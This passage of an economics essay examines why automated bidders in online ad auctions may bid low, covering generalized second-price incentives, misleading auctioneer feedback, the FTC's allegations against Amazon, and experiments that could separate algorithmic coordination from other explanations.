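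Bing's auctions are also an imperfect test of Vickrey's rule. Search engines sell several slots at once, and in a generalized second-price auction, each winner pays just enough per click to beat the next bid. With several slots for sale, bidding one's true value is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose an advertiser values a click at 10 and its rivals bid 8 and 2. If the top slot brings 100 clicks and the next one 80, the advertiser earns 200 from the top slot, where it pays 8 per click, and 640 from the lower one, where it pays 2. It should therefore bid below 8 to get the lower slot, even if nobody is coordinating.

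Later work extended the approach. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) calculated rationalizable sets for nine of the bidders that changed their bids most often in each of six markets. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) tried the method on experimental auctions, estimating each player's value as the number from 1 to 60 that gave the least regret. Experiments are useful for checking such estimates because the experimenter can assign the true values.

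### Several explanations for the same bid

A first-price bid alone isn't enough to determine the bidder's value or whether bidders are coordinating. If values are evenly distributed, 0.40 is the equilibrium bid for a bidder with a value of 0.80 and one rival, or a value of about 0.44 and nine rivals. Two programs with values of 1 could also each bid 0.40 if they are keeping each other's bids down.

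Budgets and return targets also lower bids. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* mentions exchanges that reported significant losses after moving to the first-price rule, and argues that return targets could explain lower revenue without collusion.

The set of bidders can change too. The 11 ads that Alcobendas and Zeithammer studied entered about twice as many auctions in the first two months after the switch as in the month before. By the second month, their chance of winning was about 50 percent higher than before. Alcobendas and Zeithammer infer that competition had weakened, probably because rivals moved their spending to other publishers. If bidders' values are uniformly distributed, a fall from ten bidders to five lowers the first-price equilibrium bid from 90 to 80 percent of value. An analyst who missed the departures could mistake the lower bids for coordination.

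### Feedback that misleads bidders

The minimum bid to win is simple when one ad slot is for sale, but video services often sell a whole commercial break at once. In an example from Lahaie and colleagues, two advertisers each bid 10 to run a 15-second ad in a 30-second break, and they beat a third who bids 10 to fill the whole break. Either winner could cut its bid to zero and still win if the other kept bidding 10. If the platform told both winners this and both cut their bids to zero, they would lose to the third advertiser.

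Lahaie and colleagues therefore propose feedback that remains correct when several bidders act on it together. In this example, the platform could tell each winner that it needed to bid 5. The platform's choice of feedback can affect how low bids go, even if the payment rule stays the same.

A platform could also exaggerate the competition. Foscari, Tullii and Perchet (2026), in *Do Not Trust the Auctioneer*, study a first-price auction in which real bids decide who wins, but a loser sees the higher of the best rival bid and a fake bid. They prove that believing these reports never lowers a bidder's highest optimal bid and usually raises it.

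For example, suppose a bidder has a value of 0.80 and the best rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bidder's best bid is 0.40. If the fake bids have the same distribution and the bidder believes past reports, it thinks a bid of b wins with probability b² instead of b, so it bids 0.53. Its average payment per auction rises from 0.16 to 0.28, while its average profit falls from 0.16 to 0.14.

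Learning also becomes harder for a bidder that knows how the platform generates the fake bids. When fake bids usually hide the real ones, the total loss from learning over T auctions can grow like T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a million auctions, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants. A bidder that ignores the reports learns only from its own outcomes, which is the condition under which first-price Q-learners bid low.

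Bidders may be wrong about the payment rule. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission and the state of Maryland sued Amazon over its advertising auctions. The FTC alleges that Amazon told advertisers it ran a generalized second-price auction while adding an undisclosed surcharge, known internally as a "soft reserve price". PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says* reports that, according to the complaint, advertisers paid their full bid for 4 percent of clicks in autumn 2020 and 79.1 percent in 2024. Amazon says it has always used a form of generalized second-price auction. If the allegation is correct, advertisers had good reason to bid less than a click was worth to them, in an auction that most researchers would have classified as second-price.

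### Data that could separate the explanations

The companies that run bidding programs have much of the missing information, because advertisers give them values, budgets and return targets. If researchers could match this information to logged bids, they could measure regret directly instead of assuming that it is low. The two Q-learners that bid 0.30, for example, would show high regret.

Measuring regret would not be enough to detect turn-taking under the second-price rule. If two bidders with values of 1 alternate between bidding 0.95 and 0.05, each earns 0.475 per auction. A bidder who always bid 0.95 against the same rival bids would have earned only 0.4875, so each has almost no regret, while the seller receives 0.05 per auction. Researchers would need the losing bids and the order of the winners to detect the turn-taking.

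Advertisers may also enter false values, since they can gain by misleading their own agents, as Kolumbus and Nisan showed. Researchers could check the entered values against records of the sales that followed each click.

An exchange could help explain low bids in second-price auctions by excluding the usual winner from a random sample of auctions, giving the usual loser a chance to win at a profit. A program that had been bidding low only because it always lost should then learn to bid more. If it kept bidding low after many such chances, coordination would become a more plausible explanation.

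An exchange could compare the two rules by assigning them at random to whole markets, such as countries, so that each bidding program learns under only one rule. The test would have to run for many months. Alcobendas and Zeithammer warn that short tests are likely to greatly overestimate first-price revenue, because bidders take a long time to start shading their bids properly. The exchange would also need to give bidders the same feedback under both rules.
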